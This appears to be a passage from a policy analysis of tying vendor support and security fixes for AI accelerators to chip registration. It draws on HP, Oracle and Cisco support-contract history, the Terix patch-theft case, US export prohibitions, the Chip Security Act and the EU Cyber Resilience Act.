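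tinygrad's *AM Driver* lets Tiny Corp send work to recent AMD gaming cards without amdgpu, but it still loads AMD's closed firmware. In 2024 Tiny Corp was building AI computers from AMD gaming cards and ran into faults that it traced to parts of the GPU running that firmware. TechPowerUp reported the company's complaint that it had no way to inspect the GPU's state and so could not be sure of fixing the faults itself. Tiny Corp started looking at Nvidia's RTX 4090 as a replacement, explaining, "At least we know the software is good there."

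## Server and network firmware reserved for customers with support contracts

Nvidia and AMD let anyone download their drivers, but makers of servers and network equipment have for years reserved updates for customers with support contracts. To get a file, a customer generally needs a contract or warranty for a particular machine, so the maker's support records also work as a private register.

| Maker | What an owner without cover can't get | Security fixes |
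|---|---|---|
| HP, since February 2014 | Some server firmware and the combined update package | Free |
| Oracle, since February 2010 | Any patch for the Solaris operating system | Contract required |
| Cisco | Regular updates to IOS, the software on its network devices | Free in some cases |

### HP's server firmware

Until 2014, owners of HP's main line of servers, ProLiant, could download firmware for free even after their warranty had ended, according to Burt (2014), in *HP Clarifies New Firmware Policy for ProLiant Users*. HP then announced, with only days' notice, that from 19 February customers would need a warranty or support agreement linked to their HP account. According to HP's notice, which Marion circulated to members of the resellers' association ASCDI, the warranty or agreement had to cover the product being updated.

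Customers at first had reason to think that the rule covered all firmware. Jason (2014), in *HP stops providing firmware updates to servers out of warranty*, describes how a technician went to update a storage controller in a client's ProLiant on 1 February, after a drive had failed, and found a notice that ProLiant firmware would soon require an active warranty or contract. HP then explained that it was restricting only the system ROM, which starts the server, and the firmware for some small programmable chips. Firmware for storage controllers and for iLO, the processor that lets staff manage a server remotely, stayed free. Security and safety patches also stayed free, according to iTnews' *HP promises free server security patches*.

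Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which took over HP's server business, has kept this distinction. But owners without a warranty or support agreement can't download the package combining all the updates, according to HPE's *Service Pack for ProLiant (SPP) Warranty/Support Agreement Validation*. They have to find the free files individually, which takes longer the more servers they have.

Many customers were angry. One, whose company paid up to $250,000 a year for HP support, told eWeek that the company would look for another supplier. HP had said it was following industry practice, but Burt found that vendors' policies varied. IBM also required a warranty, Cisco required customers to log in, and Dell let anyone download firmware. ASCDI asked HP about the consequences for resellers and said it was considering its options.

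HP kept the rule despite this. In October 2024, HPE told a computer consultant who had bought a used ProLiant on eBay for $150 that firmware required a support contract and wasn't sold separately (Yexley, 2024, *It looks like HP is going to charge us for Online FiOS*).

Estimates of what a contract cost in 2014 differ widely. Mackie (2014), in *HP Changing Policy on Free ProLiant Server Firmware Updates*, reported that the technology writer Ed Bott thought it could cost almost half the price of a low-end ProLiant. Rash (2014), in *HP's Sudden Firmware Update Policy Revision Shakes Customer Trust*, expected to pay about $70 a year for a small ProLiant once its warranty ended. Bott and Rash may have had different levels of support in mind. Even $70 would be 47% of what the eBay buyer paid for a similar model ten years later. Second-hand prices fall faster than support fees, so a contract that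 the first owner can easily afford can be too expensive for a later one.

The firmware updates HP withheld were often of little use. Rash owned an old ProLiant that had received no meaningful update for years, and wrote that by the time a server's normal support ended, firmware updates unrelated to security or safety were almost nonexistent. But an owner who installs new software on an old server may need a firmware update to run it. A user in the HP forum thread *BIOS updates require a paid-for contract* (2014) could not get the network port on a small HP server to work with Windows Server 2012 R2 without updating the server's start-up firmware. Another user said that restricted files were usually still available on HP's public file server, at least for the moment.

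### Oracle's patches

Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, which made Solaris and the servers that ran it, in January 2010. Sun had given security patches to everyone and reserved other recommended patches for customers with contracts, according to Halstead (2010) in *No more free patches*. Within weeks, Oracle began requiring a contract for both, and the cheapest plan cost $324 a year. Paul (2010), in *No more free patches*, a message to a mailing list for Solaris administrators, considered this the new minimum cost of running Solaris, because nobody could responsibly use an operating system without security fixes.

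HP gave up one source of pressure on customers to keep their support contracts when it exempted security fixes from the contract requirement. The owner of an old server can decide that it needs no new features, but can't know which flaws attackers will find in it next year.

Oracle didn't announce the change publicly and applied it unevenly on its website. Six days after the first message, Paul could still download one Solaris patch for ordinary PC processors without a contract, but not the equivalent patch for Sun's own processors. In March, new licence terms appeared to limit Solaris use to 90 days without a support contract, according to THE Journal's *Oracle Changes Solaris 10 Licensing and Support Options* (2010). Oracle also stopped selling Solaris support to customers who didn't pay for hardware support. It restricted firmware as well. A commenter on Slashdot (2010), whose employer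 had bought Sun equipment with a list price of over $1 million, said the employer would almost certainly buy no more.

The current rules require much of the information that a chip register would need. Oracle (2024) requires a serial number or other identification for each machine, and notice when a customer moves one to another country, except within the European Union. It doesn't have to support machines that were bought outside its authorised channels, lack their serial-number tags, or are used in breach of export rules.

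Oracle also tries to stop customers from buying one contract and sharing the patches. Customers must generally buy support for all their Oracle machines or none, including any that benefit from another machine's contract. Without this rule, a company with ten servers could cover one for $8,064 a year and copy the patches to the other nine, instead of paying $80,640 to cover them all. Nvidia could use a similar rule to discourage neoclouds from enrolling only some of their servers, if it could find out about the rest.

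Oracle customers who drop support until something breaks pay more than if they had kept it. To restore support, Oracle charges 150% of the missed fees, plus the fee for the next year. A machine that Oracle lists at $314,681 costs $37,762 a year to support. An owner who dropped support for a year and then restored it would pay $94,405 over the two years, $18,881 more than if they had kept it. If support has lapsed for more than 90 days, the owner must also pay Oracle to check the machine. Petrie's warranty condition might give owners no reason to install the licensing firmware until a chip failed, and a fee like this would partly solve that problem.

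### What the support costs

In its price list of 30 June, Oracle (2026) charges 12% of the hardware price per year for full support of its database machines, or 8% for support of the operating system alone. Oracle (2015) lists the same percentages. Over five years, full support costs 60% of the hardware price. Five years of Nvidia AI Enterprise at list price also costs 60% of the price of a $30,000 GPU.

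Operating-system support makes up two-thirds of Oracle's full fee, although patches, unlike spare parts, are easy to copy. Oracle can charge this much because most of its customers are companies that avoid breaking licences, so many have no other acceptable source of patches. Large customers probably negotiate discounts, and some of the 8% charged for operating-system support pays for help from engineers.

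Third-party maintainers repair equipment for less than its maker charges. Terix, an Oracle competitor in this business, said it could cut hardware maintenance costs by 30% or more, according to eWeek's *TERiX CEO Gets Jail Time, $100K Fine for Fraud in Oracle IP*. With a 30% discount on Oracle's full fee, support for the $314,681 machine would cost $26,433 a year. The owner would save $11,329 a year, which over five years adds up to 18% of the hardware price.

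That 18% is a poor measure of what Oracle's patches and engineers were worth to the customers who left, because the 30% comes from Terix's advertising and Terix was secretly supplying Oracle's patches. An honest maintainer, with only parts and labour to offer, would probably have to charge even less to win the same customers.

### Terix and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Terix's chief executive and three other executives set up three fake companies, with invented identities, prepaid phones and prepaid credit cards, and bought support contracts for a single server, according to MacSurfer's *Oracle Solaris patch theft lands IT-support CEO in jail for two years*. Between 2010 and 2014 they downloaded 2,700 patches and updates, which they used to support around 500 Terix customers. Requiring a serial number did little to prevent this, because files downloaded under one server's contract worked on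 many other servers.

Oracle sued, and in June 2015 Terix agreed to a judgment of $57.7 million, about $115,000 for each of those customers. The judgment also barred Terix from supplying any Solaris patches that Oracle had not made public, required it to tell its customers about the ruling, and gave Oracle the right to audit its work on Oracle equipment every year for five years, according to CIO's *Terix to pay Oracle $58M in settlement over Solaris support*. Another maintainer, Maintech, settled for $14 million. Both companies had argued that Oracle was violating antitrust law by tying updates to its support contracts, Courthouse News reported, but they settled before the argument went to trial.

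The four executives pleaded guilty in August 2017 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The chief executive went to prison for two years, and the chief operating officer for a year and a day.

In 2016 Oracle sued a much larger company, HPE, which by then was enforcing a contract requirement for its own firmware. Oracle alleged that HPE had installed Solaris patches on customers' servers not covered by an Oracle contract, and was also responsible for what Terix did for customers it shared with HPE. A district court ruled for HPE without a trial, but an appeals court revived part of the case in August 2020 (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Oracle America, Inc. v. Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co*, 2020).

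In June 2022 a jury found that HPE had infringed Oracle's copyrights and interfered with its contracts. Oracle had requested $128 million, but the jury set damages at $30 million for the infringement and $24 million for the interference, Courthouse News reported. Oracle would receive only the $30 million, according to CRN's *HPE Must Pay Oracle $30M In Long-Running Legal Dispute, Jury Rules*.

This verdict came 12 years after Oracle closed its patch site. Lawsuits did not stop Terix from copying patches for four years, but they made it very risky for any maintainer with American assets to do the same. For a company that takes the risk seriously, the recovered share r of copied software could be far below the 0.95 assumed in the first example. If r fell to 0.20, the pressure to register would rise as much as it did with the start-up check in that example, without any change to the chip. Nvidia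 would first have to withdraw the permissions that let anyone redistribute its Linux software. But r would stay near 0.95 for an owner in Shenzhen with no assets that an American court could seize.

Maintainers can also write their own software, as long as they do not copy the original code. In a later case between Oracle and the support company Rimini Street, the same appeals court held that a program does not infringe merely because it works only with someone else's program, as the law firm Fenwick explains. This ruling could protect a company that wrote new GPU kernels or tools for unregistered chips, but it would not help with signed firmware.

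### Cisco and second-hand equipment

Cisco ties access to updates to individual devices, telling customers to buy a service contract for each device and each copy of IOS on their networks. Under its service terms, products bought outside its authorised channels are not eligible even for bug fixes (Cisco). Cisco's *Third Party Maintenance Services FAQ* says that third-party maintainers may repair the equipment but have no permission to supply updates. It also warns that their spare parts may be counterfeit or lack a valid software licence. Cisco sells competing services, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger.

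Security fixes are a partial exception. The third-party maintainer Service Express quotes a Cisco policy under which customers can get help with certain vulnerabilities whatever their contract status, and Cisco may provide free updates for serious flaws case by case. One Slashdot user wrote in 2010 that owners had to call Cisco and open a case to get these fixes.

This exception helps Service Express, which can sell parts and labour while its customers get the most urgent fixes from Cisco. An Oracle customer who switches to a third-party maintainer can't get such fixes from Oracle. If Nvidia reserved repairs for registered chips but offered security fixes for all chips, it would likewise make it easier for independent repair firms to operate, but fewer machines would be open to attack. Whether a maker may withhold security fixes at all depends partly on the law.

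Cisco's warranty covers only the original user, but the company can sell service contracts to owners of used equipment. They may first need to buy a new software licence and have the device pass an inspection, according to Cisco's *Entitlement, Warranty, Software Licensing and Refurbishment*.

A chip register would need something similar. Many unregistered accelerators will have reached their owners through ordinary resale, and someone who legally bought 64 used H100s should be able to register them without finding every previous owner. Attestation could replace part of the inspection on chips that support it. The fee would have to be low, because charging $1,500 for a used GPU worth $15,000 would add ten percentage points to c, more than the 9.25% pressure in the first example.

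### Support withdrawn from Russia

Customers of HP, Oracle and Cisco could normally get updates by paying. But Oracle barred service to anyone in Russia on 3 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and added Belarus on 10 June, according to the change log in Oracle (2025). Its December 2024 policy still excluded both countries.

Oracle had introduced a similar ban for Venezuela three months earlier. When it added Russia, it widened the wording to cover anyone using its services "on behalf of" a customer there. A subsidiary in Dubai that downloaded a patch for its parent in Moscow would therefore break Oracle's terms. Oracle could end the subsidiary's contract if it found out, but the patch would still work in Moscow.

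The ban affected only access to support. Solaris servers already in Russia could keep running the versions they had, and their owners could take parts from retired machines or hire local engineers. Owners of smuggled GPUs in China have largely the same options. The main difference is that many Russian companies had bought their equipment legally and organised their work around Oracle's support, so they had to find replacements at short notice. The buyer of a smuggled server knows from the start that Nvidia won't help.

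A company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could reasonably consider Russia's experience before registering its chips. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that its country will lose American support soon after it buys them. If registration brings only updates and repairs, this risk reduces the benefit from 9.25% of the price to about 8.8%, because losing support would leave the company no worse off than an unregistered owner. But if registration requires Petrie's licensing firmware, losing support could also disable every chip. For a new $30,000 chip, a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $1,500, or 5% of the price.

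An owner risks much less from a register that controls access to services than from one that controls whether the chip runs. But an owner who follows the rules can still lose services. Oracle's March 2022 ban applied to everyone in Russia, including customers who had reported every serial number and paid every bill.

### Slow servers and fast accelerators

Server firmware changes slowly because the work servers do changes slowly. In 2014 the IT specialist Aidan Finn called HP's decision "boneheaded" and argued that owners needed regular firmware updates to keep up with other software. Mackie quotes him citing new versions of Linux every few months, VMware's vSphere every year, and Windows every 12 to 18 months. Owners could often skip one of these releases. By comparison, developers made 31 improvements in 26 days so that AMD's MI355X could run DeepSeek V4 Pro at a useful speed.

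Most such improvements go into open software, so they are not evidence that Nvidia's firmware is worth more than HP's. Firmware and drivers matter more when a new engine no longer works with the old versions, much as happened with Windows Server 2012 R2 on the small HP server. That could happen sooner on an accelerator, because its owner will probably want new models every few months.

Accelerators also bring in much more revenue. At the $15,000 a year per accelerator assumed earlier, an eight-GPU server brings in $120,000 a year, so losing 1% of its output costs $1,200 a year. Rash's support contract cost $70. An AI server's owner would therefore pay for updates that an office server's owner would not miss, but could also afford engineers to work around not having them.

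Buyers had more alternatives to HP than they have to Nvidia. A dissatisfied ProLiant customer could order its next servers from Dell and run the same copy of Windows on them, while an Nvidia customer who moves to AMD may have to replace and test much of its software. So Nvidia could impose stricter conditions than HP without losing as many sales. But if Nvidia and Supermicro required registration and Dell did not, buyers who disliked the condition could keep using Nvidia's chips by buying their servers from Dell.

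## The law on giving and withholding support

HP, Oracle and Cisco largely chose for themselves which customers to support, but an American maker of AI accelerators has less choice. US export law already forbids it to service chips it knows were smuggled, and from December 2027 a European law is due to require it to provide security fixes for free. Competition law also affects what it can demand in return for other services.

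### Servicing a smuggled chip

BIS's *Part 736* sets out the ten general prohibitions of the US Export Administration Regulations. Most concern sending something to the wrong country or customer, but General Prohibition Ten also covers what happens after export. Under it, nobody may sell, finance, store, use or "otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. GW Thompson Law calls the provision "open-ended and expansive". A matching BIS rule also covers negotiating any of these activities.

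Nvidia therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to refuse support for diverted products. If the owner of a B300 in Shenzhen reports a fault and Nvidia knows that the chip was exported illegally, an engineer who helps would break US law, even if the advice were free. The provision has no exception for security fixes. General Prohibition Seven also bars Americans from doing servicing work that they know will support military intelligence in China and several other countries, even if the equipment is outside the export rules.

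General Prohibition Ten depends on what the vendor knows. In his prepared Senate statement, Huang said Nvidia did not knowingly sell advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Even if that is true, Nvidia can learn about a diversion years after the sale, perhaps from an indictment, and would then have to stop servicing the chips involved. It can't protect itself by refusing to look, because the regulations count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge and let officials infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

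A register would produce a lot of this knowledge, which could deter honest owners from registering. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 64 used H100s in good faith for $15,000 each and registers them. If the serial numbers show that a smuggler exported them illegally, Nvidia cannot legally service them, and the company cannot legally keep using them once it knows. A company that sees a 10% chance of this faces an expected loss of $1,500 a chip, slightly more than the pressure to register in the first example, which is 9.25% of the price, or $1,388. The company would do better not to register, unless it also feared that BIS would find the chips anyway.

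Nvidia would need a licence from BIS to solve this with an amnesty that offers support to anyone who registers a smuggled chip. General Prohibition Ten has no licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that a company can use without applying.

BIS could also use the existing rules to tie support to registration. General Prohibition Nine forbids anyone to violate the terms of an export licence. If BIS made continued registration a condition of the licence for a shipment of B200s, a buyer who let the registration lapse would be breaking the export rules. General Prohibition Ten would then bar Nvidia from knowingly servicing those chips, whatever its own contract said. This would work only for future shipments that need a licence.

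### Whether a public download counts as service

Nvidia's public driver page is harder to classify. Another part of the export regulations treats software as "published" if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. Published software is mostly outside the regulations, though they still cover some encryption software. The Linux drivers that Nvidia lets anyone copy and redistribute probably come closest to the definition of "published". Files that people may download but not redistribute fit it less well.

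But General Prohibition Ten applies to servicing the GPU. Even if the driver is free of export controls, sending it to the owner of a GPU that Nvidia knows was smuggled might count as servicing that GPU. The provision does not define "service", so this is uncertain. When people download a driver anonymously, Nvidia doesn't know which GPU it is for. Nvidia surely knows that some visitors own smuggled chips, but that is different from knowing about a violation involving a particular chip. A public download is therefore probably lawful.

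If Nvidia began asking each visitor to register a serial number, the law would presumably require it to turn away those whose chips it knew were smuggled.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported AI chips are. The original version (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in the chips themselves. Later versions allowed more time and more ways to comply. In June 2026, Huizenga offered one of these as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

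Under the June text, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The term is misleading, because the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The options include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular confirmation from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
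- a delay-based location check, as in the Osaka example

Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 18 July, 16 September and 20 December 2027.

The requirement applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. An owner who keeps using H100s that arrived in Malaysia in 2024 would not have to install anything new, but selling those chips later could bring them under the rules. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

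The June text would also let Commerce verify who owns exported chips and keep a register of each chip's location and current user. Commerce could require designers, sellers and exporters, among others, to supply the information, so it could fill in much of the register without offering owners any reward. It would have to develop incentives for the industry to adopt the mechanisms, and could recommend looser export rules for chips that have them. That resembles CNAS's proposal for market access more than Petrie's warranty condition.

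The audits may be easy to defeat. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move evidence away before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical, and the replica servers in the Supermicro indictment show how this could happen. Avellar and Grunewald's random checks at short notice would avoid much of the problem.

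### Kill switches and loss of support

The bill's supporters often cite its clause on kill switches. In the June wording, the clause prevents anyone from reading the section as an instruction to Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area). *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause is narrower than that. It doesn't stop Nvidia from voluntarily adding a start-up check, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

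This clause replaced a more open approach. An earlier version told Commerce to study mechanisms that could slow a chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The June text still requires yearly studies of ways to prevent unauthorised use, which leaves some room for stronger controls later.

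Refusing support would probably not count as hindering a chip's functionality, because a working chip keeps working without it. So the clause does not appear to protect owners from losing support, but the June text does not require vendors to withdraw it either.

It could have that effect indirectly. The June text makes any breach of the section, or of rules issued under it, a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export statute, and General Prohibition Ten covers items connected with such breaches. If Commerce's final rule made it illegal to disable a location check, Nvidia could not knowingly service a chip whose owner had disabled one. The situation would be different if the check had merely failed, because the text allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Much would depend on how soon Nvidia had to treat a chip that stopped responding as suspicious.

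Congress has been more direct about chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act, which lawmakers want to pass alongside the Chip Security Act, would restrict their servicing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators softened this from a ban to a requirement that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML get American permission to service restricted tools in China. Chipmaking tools need regular attention from the maker's engineers, so withholding service can hurt their owners much more than it hurts someone with H100s and a repair shop nearby.

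### The defence bill in December 2026

By July 2026, supporters were trying to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and Beijing had denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

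On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, Faisal reported the next day, and congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act's prospects were good, but it was not yet law and its final wording could still differ from the June version.

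### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

The chip industry has mainly objected that the checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued that many data centres have no connection to outside networks, and that the technology needed validation on a global scale.

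Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips and co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account in November. He said that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions they had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relayed the interview and noted that Nvidia had not responded to a request to confirm his account.

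Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has published a record of those conversations, but other evidence supports the account. Nvidia had called software location checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated such a feature, which uses its GPUs' confidential-computing functions, before releasing it. The association's complaint is more plausible as a warning that such checks would be hard to do reliably in every data centre. Audits would cover sites with no outside connection, though they would take more staff time.

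Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described Foster's earlier plan for rules that would stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. In November 2026 Foster said that a stricter bill, to follow in the new year, would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Such a law could compel the kind of licensing that Petrie designed, which would largely remove the need for a warranty to persuade owners to accept it.

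### Free security updates in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers to support most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device. They must handle security flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people will normally use the product for less time. The act's introduction mentions microprocessors among the products that often need a longer period.

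During that period, the maker must distribute available security updates without delay and free of charge, unless the product is tailor-made for a business customer that has agreed to other terms. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. For a GPU that goes on sale in January 2028 with five years of support, a fix issued in December 2032 would have to stay available until December 2042.

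The text adopted in 2024 requires makers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027 and generally apply to products that go on the market from then on or are substantially modified later. These duties would not force Nvidia to provide free firmware fixes for an H100 that a French university bought in 2023.

The act would affect newer DGX servers, because Nvidia requires a support entitlement for their firmware. The initial three-year support term is shorter than the act's five-year minimum, and a customer should not have to buy a renewal to get a security fix. Nvidia could still charge for engineers' time and new functions. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €200 billion in sales could be fined up to €5 billion.

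Asking customers to create a free account before downloading a fix might be compatible with the act. Requiring them to prove a chip's location would be much harder to defend, since owners who refused would stay exposed to a flaw that the maker had already fixed. A European regulator would have to decide which conditions are acceptable. If European law separately required registration, a regulator could also punish unregistered owners directly, without withholding updates.

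### Tying and repair

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. American courts normally treat it as automatically illegal if the products are separate, the seller has market power in the first, and the tie affects a substantial amount of trade in the second. If any of these requirements is not met, a court can still weigh the tie's harm to competition against its benefits.

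A bare requirement to register does not fit this test well, because an entry in a register is not a product that anyone else sells. A requirement to buy Nvidia's support contract to get spare parts fits much better. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), independent repair companies challenged Kodak's policy of selling parts only to customers who used its own service or repaired their own machines. Kodak argued that competition among copier makers kept it from exploiting customers. The Supreme Court let the case go to trial. It was not convinced that this competition settled the matter, because someone who already owns an expensive machine can't easily switch.

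A buyer who knows about a registration condition can compare Nvidia's chip with AMD's before paying, but someone who bought a cluster before the condition was introduced had no chance to take it into account. Adding a condition to chips already sold is therefore legally riskier, yet a regulator most needs the tie for those chips. Nvidia could reduce the risk by selling parts to every registered owner, whoever does the repair.

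EU law bans a dominant company from making a contract conditional on obligations unrelated to the contract's subject. A European authority could ask why a customer must register a chip's address to get a fix for its memory. Nvidia would have a good answer if export law required the information, but a weaker one if it used the same data to see which customers were trying rival chips.

According to press reports in 2024, the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia penalised customers who bought other companies' chips, and the European Commission was asking whether it bundled its products. China's market regulator announced an investigation in December 2024 and, in September 2025, reported a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law. That case concerned conditions on Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. None of these inquiries was about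 registering chips, but they could make Nvidia cautious about imposing a new condition without a government order.

US copyright law gives repairers limited help. A repairer may make the temporary copy of a machine's software that forms when the machine is switched on, if the machine lawfully contains that software. Breaking a digital lock is a separate offence, but the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. In the last round, campaigners asked for one that would include business computer systems. The Librarian's October 2024 rule kept exemptions for consumer devices, vehicles and medical equipment, and added one for commercial kitchen equipment in shops and restaurants, but not one for data-centre hardware. Even a broader exemption would protect only the person who breaks the lock, and would not oblige Nvidia to supply a part or sign a firmware file.

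### The case against withholding security fixes

An unpatched server puts people other than its owner at risk. On a neocloud's GPU, a driver flaw could let one tenant read another's data, although neither tenant chose whether to register the chip. Attackers can also use a hijacked server to break into other companies' networks. Hijacking is a problem for export control too, because someone who takes over an unregistered cluster gains computing power that no regulator is tracking.

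Vendors could withhold from unregistered accelerators only the updates that add speed or functions. HP has made roughly this distinction since 2014. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to provide security updates separately from functional ones where technically feasible.

Giving everyone security fixes would weaken the tie, but perhaps not by much. Suppose security fixes account for a third of the value of drivers, CUDA and firmware in the first example. If copies circulate freely, the software's contribution to the pressure on owners falls from 0.75% of the price to 0.5%. If a start-up check makes most copies useless, it falls from 12% to 8%. Parts and repair still contribute 6%.

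Separating security fixes from improvements takes work, however, because a new driver normally contains both. Engineers have to transfer each fix to an older version and test it there. Nvidia already does this for its long-term drivers, and could keep those public while reserving newer versions for registered owners. It would need a public version for every generation of chips.

Firmware is harder, especially under Petrie's plan, in which owners who refuse licensing also miss later security fixes. Nvidia could maintain a second line of firmware without the check, but smugglers would choose it too, and owners would no longer need to accept licensing to get security fixes. In Europe, Nvidia might argue that the check is itself a security feature, but that would be hard to explain to an owner whose only new risk was that a regulator could switch off the chip.
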